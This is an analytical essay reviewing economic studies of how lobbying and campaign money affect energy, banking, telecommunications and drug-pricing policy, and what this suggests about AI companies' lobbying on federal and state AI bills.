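Kang estimates that lobbying earned an average return of 137 to 152 percent after costs, depending on the coalition. Returns this high are possible because the stakes are so large. The coal coalition spent an average of $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on and earned a return of 146 percent, which is an expected gain of about $717,000 per policy before costs. The average policy was worth $802 million to the coalition, so lobbying had to change the odds of enactment by only about 0.09 percentage points to produce that gain. Kang (2015), in *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, gives similar totals for the major oil companies, which spent $160 million lobbying on policies worth over $400 billion to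 them.

Kang also estimates that it would cost one group $3 million or more to change a policy's chances of enactment by 1.2 percentage points. On a policy worth $500 million, that change has an expected benefit of $6 million, twice the $3 million minimum. This estimate applies only to a group that lobbies alone, in the situation where its money has the most effect. The table below shows Kang's estimates for this case.

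| Spending | Opponent of a policy otherwise certain to pass | Supporter of a policy otherwise certain to fail |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −0.12 points | +0.005 points |
| $66,000 | −0.40 points | +0.017 points |
| $3,000,000 | −1.19 points | +0.050 points |

The 1.2 points apply only to opponents, and even for them the confidence interval includes zero. A supporter who spent $3 million on the same $500 million policy could expect to get back at most $250,000. The first row is also hard to believe, because it implies that $1,000 spent against a $500 million policy can be worth $600,000. The formula is steepest near zero spending, and Kang had no data on spending per policy to check it against.

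The high returns are partly built into Kang's model, which assumes that a coalition lobbies only when it expects to come out ahead. No data could have produced a negative average return. The size of the return depends heavily on how fast the effect of money diminishes. When Kang treated all the coalitions' lobbying as energy lobbying, the estimated returns rose to between 212 and 237 percent. With a different contest formula, they fell to between 102 and 116 percent. Simpler methods also have problems. According to Kang, an earlier study of universities that lobbied for federal grants assumed that a university would get nothing if it did not lobby, which probably makes lobbying look more profitable than it is.

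In the 1970s, Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in politics compared with the value of the policies at stake, and economists have puzzled over this since. In Kang's model, the average dollar spent on lobbying earns a lot but the next dollar only breaks even, so firms have no reason to spend more. That still does not explain why lobbyists charge so little for such a valuable service. Kang suspects that only some firms have the access or organization they need to lobby effectively.

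### The Waxman–Markey bill

The Waxman–Markey bill of 2009 was the closest the United States had come to a national limit on greenhouse gases. Its cap-and-trade system, which let companies trade emission permits, would have cut emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83 percent below by 2050. The House passed the bill in June 2009, and Senate leaders gave up on it in July 2010. Companies spent over $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14 percent of all US lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010, according to the economist Kyle Meng in *Political lobbying and climate policy*.

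To estimate the effect of this lobbying, Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, first had to identify which companies would have gained from the bill and which would have lost. They used market prices because companies' own statements about this are unreliable. Meng (2014) explains the method in *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets*. Intrade, an online betting exchange, offered a contract that paid out only if a US cap-and-trade law passed by the end of 2010. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 40 cents, bettors on average give the law about a 40 percent chance. Meng compared changes in this price with changes in each company's share price, after allowing for movements in the overall market. For example, if a company's shares rise by an extra 0.5 percent when the law's chances fall by 10 points, investors expect the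 law to cost the company about 5 percent of its value.

Some evidence suggests that investors understood the bill. The bill gave free permits to certain manufacturers that spent more than 5 percent of the value of their output on energy. Meng found that its expected effect on share values was about 6 percentage points better for companies just above this threshold than for companies just below it.

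Meng and Rode then compared each company's expected gain or loss with its lobbying spending. Companies with more at stake spent more. The expected losers included Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford, while General Electric and the utility PG&E were among the big spenders that stood to gain, according to *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019). Using a contest model to interpret the spending, Meng and Rode found that the losers' lobbying was more effective than the winners'. They calculated that lobbying as a whole reduced the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 percent, according to *Climate Undermined by Lobbying* (Fernandez, 2019).

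The $60 billion social cost is an expected cost, calculated by multiplying these 13 points by $467 billion, an estimate of the worldwide climate damage that the bill would have prevented. Even without lobbying, the bill would have had a 45 percent chance of failing. Democrats lost the 60-seat Senate majority they needed to overcome a filibuster, and President Obama gave priority to health care. If lobbying could only have hurt the bill, it accounted for 13 of the 58 points in the bill's final chance of failure, so the probability that lobbying killed the bill is about 22 percent.

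Meng and Rode suggest that the losers might have lobbied better because they organized more easily, knew more about what the bill would do, or had more influence through their lobbying on related issues. The data cannot show which of these is right. Kang's discussion of energy policy adds a more general reason. A bill's supporters have to win at every stage, from committee to the president's signature, while its opponents need to win only once. Opponents can also point out that nobody knows what a new law will do.

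Both the size and the direction of the estimate depend on this difference in effectiveness. The expected winners outspent the losers, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from EPIC, the University of Chicago institute where Rode works. If both sides' money had been equally effective, lobbying would probably have had little net effect or even helped the bill. Yet Meng's 2014 paper on the same bill found that 1 percent more lobbying went with a 0.36 percent larger gain among winners and a 0.45 percent larger loss among losers, which is not a significant difference. The two analyses may have treated the lobbying records differently, but their disagreement is a reason to treat the 13-point estimate as uncertain.

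The betting market was also tiny, with 143 traders and $190,000 in total trades, according to Meng's 2014 paper. One trader bought 38 percent of the contracts. Meng's results were similar on days when the two largest traders were absent, which makes manipulation less of a worry but doesn't rule out other problems with such a small market.

Meng and Rode have published their data and code, so other researchers can check the calculations. A newer simulation of the bill, *Mathematical Modeling, Analysis and Simulation Utilizing Machine Learning Tools* (2025), also suggests that lobbying had an effect. The simulated House passes the bill by a wide margin without lobbying and by 231 votes to 203 with it, which is closer to the real result. This is weak evidence, because the modelers already knew the result and adding another factor to a model often improves its fit.

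### Why the two estimates differ so much

Part of the gap comes from what the studies measured. Kang's average covers hundreds of proposals, most of which never left committee. Opponents can do little to lower the chances of a proposal that is almost sure to fail, whereas Waxman–Markey started with a 55 percent chance of passing in Meng and Rode's model. Spending also differed. The four coalitions together spent an average of about $450,000 on each energy policy that any of them lobbied on, while companies spent more than 1,500 times as much on Waxman–Markey. Per dollar spent, the net effect in Kang's study is larger than the effect in Meng and Rode's.

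However, the difference between ordinary proposals and a landmark bill cannot be the whole explanation. Cap and trade was already a major issue in the 2007–2008 Congress, and Kang's slides list it among the failed proposals. Kang's data therefore include a landmark proposal much like Waxman–Markey, yet the largest effect for any policy is only 0.4 points. This is probably because Kang could not observe how much the coalitions spent on each policy. The model predicts the same effect for two regulations that affect the same coalitions, score the same in polls and attract lobbying from the same groups, even if one is a minor rule and the other would transform the industry.

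The results also depend on how a researcher groups the companies. Suppose opponents spend $300 million against a bill with a 55 percent chance of passing, and nobody lobbies for it. Under Kang's fitted formula, they lower the bill's chance by about 2.4 points if they act as one coalition. If they are 100 companies that each spend $3 million, they lower it by about 30 points, because diminishing returns apply to each company separately. Neither number is a reliable forecast, since Kang estimated the formula from four coalitions that spent far less per policy. But the 13-point effect that Meng and Rode found is well within this range.

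The two studies count spending differently too. Kang estimated each firm's spending on energy lobbying from the share of its lobbied bills that dealt with energy. Meng's 2014 paper found $1.5 billion in lobbying records that mentioned Waxman–Markey or related bills, but many of those filings also covered other subjects, so the true amount must be lower. The later study's figure of $700 million is less than half of the $1.5 billion. An abstract by Rode, apparently of an earlier version of the study with Meng, gives average returns of over 400 percent, far above Kang's, and an effect on the bill of up to 12 points.

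Kang's finding that most energy lobbying achieved very little is more secure than the finding that opponents get more for their money. Kang tried different assumptions about the definition of a policy, the cost of starting to lobby and the coalitions' positions, and the average effect was never more than 0.34 points. The finding about opponents depends on the form of Kang's main model, in which money has the most effect when supporters spend it on hopeless proposals or opponents spend it on proposals that are sure to pass. Most energy proposals had poor odds, so opponents had little reason to lobby against them, yet they often did. The model can fit this only if opponents' money is very powerful. When Kang used a formula without this pattern in money's effects, the difference between the two sides disappeared.

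### Predictions for AI bills

If AI lobbying works like energy lobbying, it will have almost no effect on whether most AI provisions in Congress become law, because most of them will fail anyway. It could still be very profitable. If a rule would cost a company $1 billion, spending $2 million to oppose it breaks even by lowering the rule's chance of passing by 0.2 percentage points. The rapid growth in AI companies' lobbying is therefore better evidence of how much they have at stake than of how much influence they have.

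Lobbying could matter much more for a single landmark bill, such as a federal law requiring safety tests before release, if the bill has a realistic chance of passing and many companies spend heavily on it. Lobbying could plausibly lower that chance by 10 percentage points or more, but this estimate rests on one climate bill and a contested model. Researchers could test the prediction with the Waxman–Markey method if such a bill had an active betting market, since Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia are publicly traded. The prediction would look wrong if heavy lobbying on several such bills barely changed their chances of passing.

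The evidence also suggests, less firmly, that opponents of a bill will get more per dollar of lobbying than supporters. This fits the earlier prediction that AI companies will find it easier to block laws than to pass them. The prediction would be wrong if companies regularly won new federal laws against opponents who spent as much as they did. If they mostly failed, that would be weaker evidence for it, because most bills fail whether or not anyone lobbies against them.

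Sponsors of a major bill may be able to reduce opposition to it. Meng and Rode calculate that giving more free permits to the companies with the most to lose would have improved Waxman–Markey's chances. Sponsors of an AI testing bill have no permits to give away, but later deadlines or narrower duties for some developers could have a similar effect. These concessions would also weaken the law.

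## Comparisons of banks, telephone companies and the states that regulate them

Congress passes so few bills that Kang needed a model to estimate what energy lobbying achieved. Regulators, by contrast, make thousands of decisions about particular banks and particular prices, and these vary enough for researchers to compare firms or states directly. A typical study estimates an equation like this one for each firm or state in each year:

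y = b × L + c × X + s + t + e

- y is the outcome, such as whether a regulator penalized a bank.
- L is political activity, such as lobbying spending.
- X stands for measured differences, such as size and profits.
- s is a separate constant for each firm or state, which absorbs anything about it that stays the same over time.
- t is a separate constant for each year, which absorbs anything that affects everyone equally.
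- e is whatever remains.

The estimated effect of lobbying, b, will be wrong if the error term, e, contains something that drives both lobbying and the outcome, such as trouble that a bank sees coming. Because of this selection problem, researchers look for an instrument, which is something that changes how much a firm lobbies but has no other connection to the outcome.

The constant s is hard to use for firms. A firm that lobbies one year has a 92 percent chance of lobbying the next, according to figures cited by de Figueiredo and Richter, so few firms can be observed both before and after they start lobbying. Some of the main banking estimates leave s out and rely on measured differences instead.

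The constant t limits what a comparison of firms can show. Suppose lobbying persuades Congress to loosen a rule for every lender. Lenders that never lobbied benefit too, so comparing them with lenders that did shows no effect. Comparing firms can reveal favors to particular firms, but detecting changes in rules that bind everyone requires comparing states or countries. Most of the banking studies compare firms and most of the telecommunications studies compare states, so they measure different effects of lobbying.

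### Mortgage lenders before the 2008 crisis

Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011), in *A Fistful of Dollars*, matched lobbying disclosures to the mortgage records of almost 9,000 lenders in 378 metropolitan areas. They searched the disclosures for bills about mortgage lending and securitization, the packaging of loans into securities to sell to investors. They divided each firm's total lobbying spending evenly among the issues on its form. By this count, the lenders spent about half a billion dollars lobbying on mortgage issues from 1999 to 2006.

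Lenders that lobbied on these issues made riskier loans. Their mortgages were larger relative to borrowers' incomes, on average by 0.15 times annual income, or about 8 percent of the average loan-to-income ratio. When a lender's lobbying rose by one standard deviation, the share of its loans that it sold rose by 11 percent and its lending grew 3 percentage points faster. In areas where lobbying lenders had expanded fastest, more borrowers were behind on their payments in 2008. Expansion that was one standard deviation faster was associated with a delinquency rate almost 1.5 percentage points higher.

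The innocent explanation is that lenders in the risky part of the market lobbied on mortgage rules because they had more to lose from them. Igan and colleagues ran several tests that bear on this. Lobbying on unrelated financial issues, such as money laundering, was not associated with larger loans, so a general habit of lobbying cannot explain the result. When states passed laws against predatory lending, lobbying lenders cut their loan sizes more than other lenders did. The estimated effect on delinquency grew when the researchers used an instrument based on lenders' market shares in 1998 and the distance from lenders' headquarters to Washington, on the theory that lobbying costs more from far away.

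The first two tests do not rule out the innocent explanation. A lender that specializes in risky mortgages would lobby on mortgage bills and not on money laundering, and a law against risky mortgages would affect it more than other lenders. The instrument helps more, but it is valid only if a lender's 1998 market share had nothing to do with an area's later lending conditions. Igan and colleagues decline to claim that lobbying caused the lending, because the lenders that lobbied most may have been "the risky type to begin with."

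The study is good evidence of who wanted loose rules, but only weak evidence that lobbying kept them loose. Igan and colleagues point out that 93 percent of the bills to tighten lending rules between 1999 and 2006 never became law, while two important bills that encouraged looser lending did. But about 99 percent of the energy bills in Kang's data failed too, so a 93 percent failure rate is not unusual. Lenders that did not lobby worked under the same federal rules, so comparing them with lenders that did cannot show whether lobbying affected those rules.

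### Penalties for banks

Enforcement is a better test because regulators decide it one bank at a time. *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Lambert, 2015) covers 11,115 US banks from 1999 to 2012. Federal regulators took 2,422 severe actions against them, mostly orders to stop an unsafe practice or formal agreements to fix one. The average bank had about a 2 percent chance of such an action in any year. Lobbying lowered that chance by 0.8 percentage points, after allowing for size, age, state, year and financial health. The effect was more than twice as large during the 2007–2009 banking crisis. Lambert (2019), the journal version, reports a reduction of 44.7 percent.

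Few banks lobbied, so the percentage reduction represents a small number of actions. The 2015 version contains 1,355 cases of a bank lobbying in a given year, just over 1 percent of the total. At the average rate, regulators would have taken about 30 severe actions in those cases, and a reduction of 0.8 percentage points means about 11 fewer over fourteen years. The finding is therefore more fragile than the sample of 11,115 banks suggests, though a single missed action against a very large bank could matter a great deal.

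Some banks may have been healthier than others in ways that Lambert could not measure, because regulators keep their ratings of banks confidential. Lambert approximated the ratings from public accounts and then used two instruments, the distance from a bank's headquarters to Washington and the number of offices it had in 1998. The reduction was 1.3 points with these instruments, and 1.1 to 1.6 points when Lambert instead paired lobbying banks with similar banks that did not lobby.

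Neither instrument is ideal. The number of offices partly measures size, and regulators may treat large banks differently for reasons unrelated to lobbying. Lambert controlled for size, and the result survived the removal of the largest tenth of banks. The distance measure mostly compares banks within the same state, because the equation already allows for differences between states. A difference of a few hundred kilometers is unlikely to change the cost of lobbying much. The spending estimate is also implausible if taken literally, because it implies that an extra $1 million of lobbying lowers a bank's annual risk by 3.3 points, more than the average risk.

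If troubled banks lobby more, lobbying banks should face more penalties, which would make lobbying look less effective than it is. That version of the innocent explanation cannot account for Lambert's result. Another version, that banks use lobbying to give regulators accurate information, could. For example, a bank with weak accounts may show regulators that it has a sound plan to recover. Lambert reasoned that such banks should then do well. Instead, Lambert reports in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, a summary of the published paper for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, that lobbying banks had 12 percent more default risk and almost 50 percent lower returns on assets. Lambert concludes that regulatory capture fits the evidence better, but accepts that information may also play a part.

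Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel (2023), in *Informational Lobbying and Regulatory Enforcement*, defend the information account. They start from a puzzle. If lobbying helped guilty firms escape, guilty firms would lobby more, and a sensible regulator would investigate the firms that lobby. In their model, lobbying is a costly way for a firm to reveal what it would gain from breaking a rule and how much harm that would do. A regulator with limited staff may then go easier on three kinds of firm:

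- firms that would break the rule whatever the regulator did
- firms with so little to gain that a light check is enough to deter them
- firms whose violations would do little harm

The regulator can spend the time it saves on cases where an investigation achieves more.

They tested this on 173 large US bank holding companies and the banks they own. Well-governed companies that lobbied had fewer enforcement actions against their banks than well-governed companies that didn't, while lobbying went with more enforcement actions among badly governed companies. Lobbying was also associated with better later performance, but only at the well-governed companies. A regulator that just did favors for lobbyists would have no obvious reason to refuse the badly governed ones. But well-run companies may just be better at lobbying, and good governance is only a rough proxy for the private information in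 the model.

The different samples may explain why lobbying was associated with worse performance in Lambert's study and better performance in this one. Together, the studies make it fairly likely that some lobbying banks got lighter treatment, but they do not settle whether those banks deserved it.

Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel also found that companies were more likely to lobby when they had strong governance and their banks were performing poorly. An earlier study they cite found that large banks with weaker credit and more vulnerable balance sheets lobbied more. Firms with problems to explain do seem to lobby more, so no study of banks can treat lobbying as random.

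### Bailout money

In 2008 the US government created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) to support the financial system. Its first and largest part invested $205 billion in financial institutions. Officials chose which applicants to fund, so these too were decisions about individual firms.

Duchin and Sosyura (2012), in *The politics of government investment*, found that politically connected firms were more likely to receive government investment than otherwise similar firms. They counted lobbying, campaign contributions, connected directors and location in a relevant politician's district as connections. An earlier version, *TARP Investments* (2010), highlights ties to members of the congressional finance committees and seats on the boards of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

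Two features of the study reduce the selection problem. Duchin and Sosyura collected data on applications as well as approvals. Without the applications, connected banks could have seemed favored only because more of them applied. Banks also choose their locations less deliberately than their lobbying budgets, since few would have chosen a headquarters with a future bailout in mind. Still, legislators from places with important banks may seek seats on finance committees, and officials may know more about a bank whose director sits on a Federal Reserve board. If this knowledge had helped officials choose sound banks, the investments in connected firms should have done well, but they did worse than investments in other firms.

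Li (2013) also found that political and regulatory connections raised a bank's chance of receiving TARP money. Before the program, connected banks had increased their lending at about the same rate as others, so a difference in loan demand is a less likely explanation. Li found that the money still increased bank lending substantially, so political influence over who received it did not defeat one of the program's main purposes.

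Among the mortgage lenders that Igan and colleagues studied, lobbying was associated with a 7-percentage-point higher chance of a bailout, when less than 1 percent of all lenders received one. This is a large difference, but lobbying lenders were bigger and had suffered more from the crisis, and the study could not measure everything officials considered. Shares of lobbying lenders also gained an extra 27 percent when the government announced the bailout. This may reflect their connections, or it may be because badly damaged firms had the most to gain from a rescue.

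Individual cases can show how a favor might work, but not how common favors were. Igan and colleagues quote a Wall Street Journal report about OneUnited, a troubled Boston bank that received $12 million in aid although it did not look like a candidate for it. The newspaper said one apparent factor was that the chair of the House Financial Services Committee had interceded.

In banking, then, the evidence that individual firms received favors is considerably better than the evidence that lobbying changed the rules for all of them. The rules regulators wrote after 2008 offer a more direct test of the second claim.

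### The price of a telephone line

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service to competition. New companies could not easily run their own wires to every customer, so the Act let them rent the existing ones from the incumbents. State commissions set the rent. The incumbents, chiefly the regional Bell companies, wanted it high, while the entrants wanted it low. The entrants included AT&T and MCI, large long-distance companies with plenty of money for politics.

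The Act required these prices to reflect costs, but they varied far more than costs plausibly could. At the end of 2002, a line in the densest areas cost $7.70 a month in Manhattan and $12.14 in Houston. In Little Rock the price rose from $14.00 in 1998 to $18.75 in 2000, then fell to $11.86 in 2002, although the wires had hardly changed.

De Figueiredo and Edwards (2005), in *Does Private Money Buy Public Policy?*, asked whether campaign contributions explain some of this. They collected more than 53,000 contributions, worth over $22 million, from telecommunications interests to candidates for state legislatures. For each state and two-year election cycle, they calculated the entrants' share of the money, which gave them 133 observations. When that share rose by 10 percentage points, the price of a line fell by about 4 percent, or 60 cents a month.

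Commissions set the prices, but legislators could pressure them through budgets, hearings and appointments. An entrant that gave money to a legislator may have expected this kind of help. Contributions in the previous election cycle had no clear effect. De Figueiredo and Edwards take this as a sign of short-term exchange, which is easier to hide when the favor comes from a commission than when it comes from the legislator's own vote.

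A simple comparison of states shows no effect of contributions. The effect appears only when the equation includes the constant s, so that it compares each state with itself over time. This method is reasonable, because an incumbent with a long history in a state may have influence that its current contributions do not reflect. But the result then depends on changes over just three election cycles.

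Causation could also run the other way. De Figueiredo and Edwards found that past prices did not predict later contributions, which is evidence against contributions responding to past prices. But if entrants expected a commission to cut the price it set, they might have moved into the state and started giving money there before the cut. Contributions and prices would then change in the same cycle even if the money had no influence.

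Their instrument cannot exclude this possibility. They sorted the observations into thirds by the entrants' share of contributions and used the rank of 1, 2 or 3 as the instrument. Since the rank comes from the contributions, whatever distorts the contributions can also distort the rank. The 2005 abstract says that the result holds up with an instrument, but the abstract of the journal version, De Figueiredo and Edwards (2007), omits this claim.

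Both versions also report how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to explain away the result. It would have to be more than five times as closely related to the entrants' share as the measured causes are. This is reassuring if the measured causes, such as which party controls the legislature, are a fair sample of everything that matters. But entrants' expectations about future prices might be much more important than any of them.

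The contributions are also surprisingly small, averaging little more than $100,000 per state per election cycle. Suppose incumbents gave $60,000 in a state and entrants gave $40,000. By giving $20,000 more, the entrants would raise their share from 40 to 50 percent and save about 60 cents a month on every line they rented. With 100,000 lines, they would recover the $20,000 in about ten days. A return that high suggests that contributions are partly a proxy for other efforts to influence regulation. De Figueiredo and Edwards wanted to include lobbying but could not find comparable data for the states.

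Rivals' contributions can offset each other here too. If the incumbents responded by giving another $30,000, the entrants' share would return to 40 percent and the predicted price to its old level. The study does not test this directly, because it measures contributions as shares and so assumes that only relative amounts matter. But a later paper by the same two researchers, *The Market for Legislative Influence over Regulatory Policy*, found that telecommunications interests responded defensively to their rivals' contributions.

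### Mobile telephones, where the companies agreed

The early US mobile industry had a different pattern of interests. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national telecommunications regulator, licensed two operators in each area and let the states decide whether to regulate prices. About half chose not to. The two operators competed for customers, but both would normally prefer to set their own prices. Their customers were not organized in a comparable way.

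*Lobbying and Regulation in a Political Economy* (Duso 2001) uses data on 122 metropolitan markets from 1984 to 1988. In a simple comparison, light users paid about 7 percent more in regulated markets than in unregulated ones, and heavy users paid about the same. This suggests that price regulation failed, though none of the differences was statistically significant.

Duso argued that this comparison is misleading because companies could influence which states regulated them. The study therefore modeled states' choice to regulate together with prices with and without regulation, and used the results to predict what prices in unregulated markets would have been under regulation. The published version, Duso (2005), found that regulation had no significant effect on prices in states that adopted it but would have lowered prices in states that did not. Duso attributes this to companies successfully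 fighting regulation hardest where it would have cost them most.

If Duso is right, this is a real case of the selection problem in the invented example of the twenty bills. But the data Duso describes cover prices, costs, demand and politics, not lobbying, so the lobbying is an inference from the pattern. Regulators might have produced the same pattern on their own, for instance by avoiding markets where they knew too little about costs to set a sensible price.

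Mara Faccio and Luigi Zingales compared countries in *Political Determinants of Competition in the Mobile Telecommunication Industry* and similarly found that politically connected operators distort the rules in their favor and restrict competition. Countries differ in too many ways for this to be strong evidence of cause and effect, but the study does concern rules for a whole market.

There is less evidence on lobbying at the FCC itself. In the best-known study, John de Figueiredo and Emerson Tiller (2001) examined how companies lobby the agency rather than whether they succeed. They found that firms tend to avoid outside lobbyists when company secrets are at risk.

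The telecommunications evidence concerns rules that apply to a whole industry, and the evidence on line prices is the most convincing. It provides little information about favors to single firms, because a state's price for a line applied to every entrant.

### Enforcement, exemptions and rival AI companies

If AI resembles banking, companies' influence will show most in decisions about particular firms, such as whether a regulator opens an investigation, grants an exemption or extends a deadline. The telephone prices also support the earlier prediction about technical terms, since a small change in which models a rule covers could matter as much to a developer as the price of a line did to AT&T. This influence is hard to see. *Empirical Models of Lobbying* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2019) notes that what a firm wants may be very specific and buried in pages of regulation.

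The prediction would be wrong if AI companies regularly won or blocked major laws while regulators treated heavy and light lobbyists alike for similar violations. Researchers will struggle to test statistically whether regulators treat them alike, because only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. Lambert studied more than 11,000 banks and still found a difference of only about 11 enforcement actions. Researchers will instead have to compare similar cases closely, such as two developers that both fail to report a serious incident. Even then, a lenient decision could reflect better information about the incident, so it would help if regulators published their reasons for closing a case.

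When a rule helps one company at another's expense, the rivals' lobbying money should partly cancel out. An exemption for smaller developers or for models that anyone can download would probably divide the industry like this. Where all the developers want the same thing, such as lower fines, they will be more like the two mobile operators, and any opposition will have to come from outside the industry. An even contest between companies may still not produce a good rule for the public, because both sides may want weaker safety requirements than the public does.

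State AI laws may eventually allow a test like the one for telephone lines. The prediction that rival developers' spending offsets would look doubtful if the balance of spending between them shifted in several states and the disputed terms did not change with it. It would also look doubtful if the terms tracked the industry's total spending even where rivals were evenly matched.

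## Drug pricing laws in the United States: where the industry won and where it lost

Statistical comparisons require many banks or many states, but we can also follow one lobby through repeated fights over the same question. Since 2003, the US drug industry has fought four times over whether Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people, may negotiate drug prices. The industry kept negotiation out of the law in 2003 and 2010, lost in 2022, and in 2025 won back part of what it had lost.

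### Two decades of spending

Wouters (2020), in *Lobbying Expenditures and Campaign Contributions by the Pharmaceutical and Health Product Industry*, found that the industry spent $4.7 billion on federal lobbying from 1999 to 2018, more than any other industry, and $1.3 billion on federal and state campaign contributions, both in 2018 dollars. The total equals about 0.1 percent of what Americans spent on prescription drugs over the same years.

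The totals are only a rough guide to what drugmakers spent on any one fight, because they include spending by medical device companies and by pharmacy benefit managers, which bargain with drugmakers on behalf of insurers. They also cover many subjects. Between 1998 and 2004, the twenty largest drug companies and their two trade groups lobbied on more than 1,600 pieces of legislation, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review written for emergency physicians.

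The contributions went to people with power over drug laws. Of the 40 members of Congress who received the most, 39 served during the period on a committee that handles health legislation, and 24 held a senior position on one. The industry gave more to Republicans than to Democrats in every election cycle except 2008 and 2010, the only two cycles in the period when Democrats controlled both chambers throughout. Democrats controlled both again in 2021 and 2022, and the industry again departed from its usual preference for Republicans, according to Pink Sheet's *Pharma Spent Record Amount on Lobbying in 2022*. This pattern suggests that contributions are a response to political power at least as much as a source of it.

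Wouters's study is descriptive and does not compare contributions with votes. The final votes on the 2022 negotiation law could not show an effect of contributions because party accounts for every vote, with all voting Democrats in favor and all voting Republicans opposed.

### 2003 and 2010: two wins under different parties

In 2003 Congress created Part D, Medicare's prescription drug benefit. Private insurers run the plans and bargain with drugmakers, and the law barred the government from negotiating prices itself. The drug industry spent more than $116 million on lobbying and campaign donations that year, according to a Center for Public Integrity count reported in *Pharma industry prescribes record dosage of lobbying funds* (Dermatology Times, 2005). Billy Tauzin, the House committee chair who had crafted the law, soon left Congress to run PhRMA, the industry's main trade group.

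Factors other than lobbying also contributed to this result. Republicans held Congress and the White House, and many of them preferred private bargaining on principle. The ban was also one clause in a bill that gave millions of older people drug coverage, so legislators who disliked the ban had to weigh it against a popular benefit.

By 2010 Democrats were in control, and the industry won again by making a deal. According to Wouters, PhRMA supported President Obama's health reform, the Affordable Care Act, only after the administration and the Senate Finance Committee's chair promised that Medicare would still not negotiate prices and that cheaper drugs from Canada would stay out. The industry's lobbying spending had peaked in 2009, at $318 million. What it offered in return was mostly an agreement not to fight the bill. This mattered because the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate and Democrats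 had exactly 60, so a rich lobby could have defeated it by persuading one senator to switch.

The first negotiated prices took effect in 2026, twenty years after Part D coverage began, and that delay alone was worth many billions of dollars to drugmakers.

### 2022: the loss

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 required Medicare to negotiate prices for some of its most expensive drugs. The industry opposed it and spent a record $373.7 million on lobbying that year. The Senate passed the bill 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

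Budget rules made this possible because a procedure called reconciliation lets the Senate pass measures that change federal spending or taxes with a simple majority. Drug price negotiation qualified easily because it saves money. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, expected it to save Medicare $98.5 billion over ten years, according to KFF's *People with Medicare Will Face Higher Costs for Some Orphan Drugs* (2025). Those savings also helped pay for the rest of the bill, so removing negotiation would have left its sponsors with a funding gap.

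The industry's final months of lobbying did not weaken the negotiation provisions overall. According to Citeline's *Medicare Price Negotiation Savings Would Rise To $101Bn With Revisions To Legislation*, CBO found that the Senate's revised text would save nearly $23 billion more than the version the House had approved the previous fall. But the industry may have gained a good deal before that. In 2019 the House passed a much broader bill that would also have offered the negotiated prices to private insurers. In September 2021 three Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee joined Republicans to block a similar plan, and Democrats settled for a narrower one.

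The law that passed also limited which drugs Medicare can select for negotiation. Medicare can select a pill only if at least 7 years have passed since its approval, and a biologic (a drug made from living cells) only after 11. Congress exempted drugs approved for a single rare disease, which KFF describes as a response to the industry's concern that negotiation would discourage research on such diseases.

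The $98.5 billion probably overstates what the industry lost. In a letter of July 2026, CBO reported that negotiation and a separate penalty for fast price increases had saved less than it first estimated. The same law capped what Part D patients pay out of pocket each year, and spending on that part of the law rose much more than expected because people used more drugs. CBO had first projected that the law's main drug provisions would together cut deficits by $129 billion over 2022–2031, but it now projects that the provisions will increase deficits. Much of that change comes from the patient cap rather than from negotiation, though Republican committee chairmen took it as proof that the law's "drug pricing scheme" had failed (House Budget Committee, 2026). Greater use means more sales for drugmakers, although the law also makes them bear more of Part D's costs.

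### 2025: winning ground back

Three years later, Republicans controlled Congress and were writing their own reconciliation bill. The industry wanted it to include the EPIC Act, which would have lengthened the wait before Medicare could select pills for price negotiation. If the wait had been 11 years from the start, 13 of the first 25 drugs selected would not have been eligible, according to KFF. The industry also wanted a wider exemption for orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, and it wanted to keep out "most favored nation" pricing, President Trump's plan to tie US drug prices to lower prices abroad.

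The law left out most favored nation pricing (Axios, 2025) and widened the orphan exemption, but it did not include the EPIC Act. Cost may partly explain why the orphan provision passed and the EPIC Act did not. A preliminary CBO estimate put the cost of the EPIC Act at about $10 billion over a decade, and Axios (2025) reported that this could hurt its chances while conservatives were demanding deep spending cuts. CBO's first estimate for the orphan provision was only $4.9 billion.

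The orphan provision made two changes:

- A drug approved only for rare diseases is now exempt however many of them it treats. Before, it lost the exemption with the second disease.
- If an orphan drug later wins approval for a common disease, the 7- or 11-year wait starts only then. Before, it started with the drug's first approval.

The second change delays price negotiation for Keytruda, a cancer drug on which Medicare and its patients spent $5.6 billion in 2023. Merck won approval for it in September 2014 for melanoma, as an orphan drug, and in October 2015 for a common lung cancer. The 13 months between those approvals no longer count toward the 11-year wait, so Medicare can first select Keytruda in 2027 instead of 2026, and a negotiated price can take effect in 2029 instead of 2028. If Medicare would have obtained a 22 percent discount, the average in the first round of negotiation,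 the one-year delay would cost Medicare and its patients about $1.2 billion at 2023 spending levels.

CBO had not fully accounted for Keytruda and two other cancer drugs, Opdivo and Darzalex, in its first estimate. In October 2025 it raised its estimate of the orphan provision's cost to $8.8 billion over 2025–2034, and possibly as much as $10.9 billion, according to the Ways and Means Democrats. If Congress chose the provision over the EPIC Act because it looked half as expensive, it relied on an estimate that was too low.

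KFF compares the $8.8 billion with the $98.5 billion that negotiation was supposed to save and concludes that the industry's gain is close to a tenth. This share is approximate because the two figures cover different decades. Not all of the gain can count as a lobbying success, either. Groups for patients with rare diseases also asked for the change, and BioCentury's *CBO confirms unexpected costs of Orphan Cures Act* (2025) calls the windfall for the makers of the three cancer drugs unintentional. Still, the industry lobbied for the provision, and few people were watching because, as the Petrie-Flom Center (2025), a health-law institute at Harvard, noted, attention went to the law's cuts to the health safety net. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2025) puts the cuts to Medicaid and children's health insurance alone at $990 billion over ten years, which is more than a hundred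 times the cost of the orphan provision.

### 2026: the program survives

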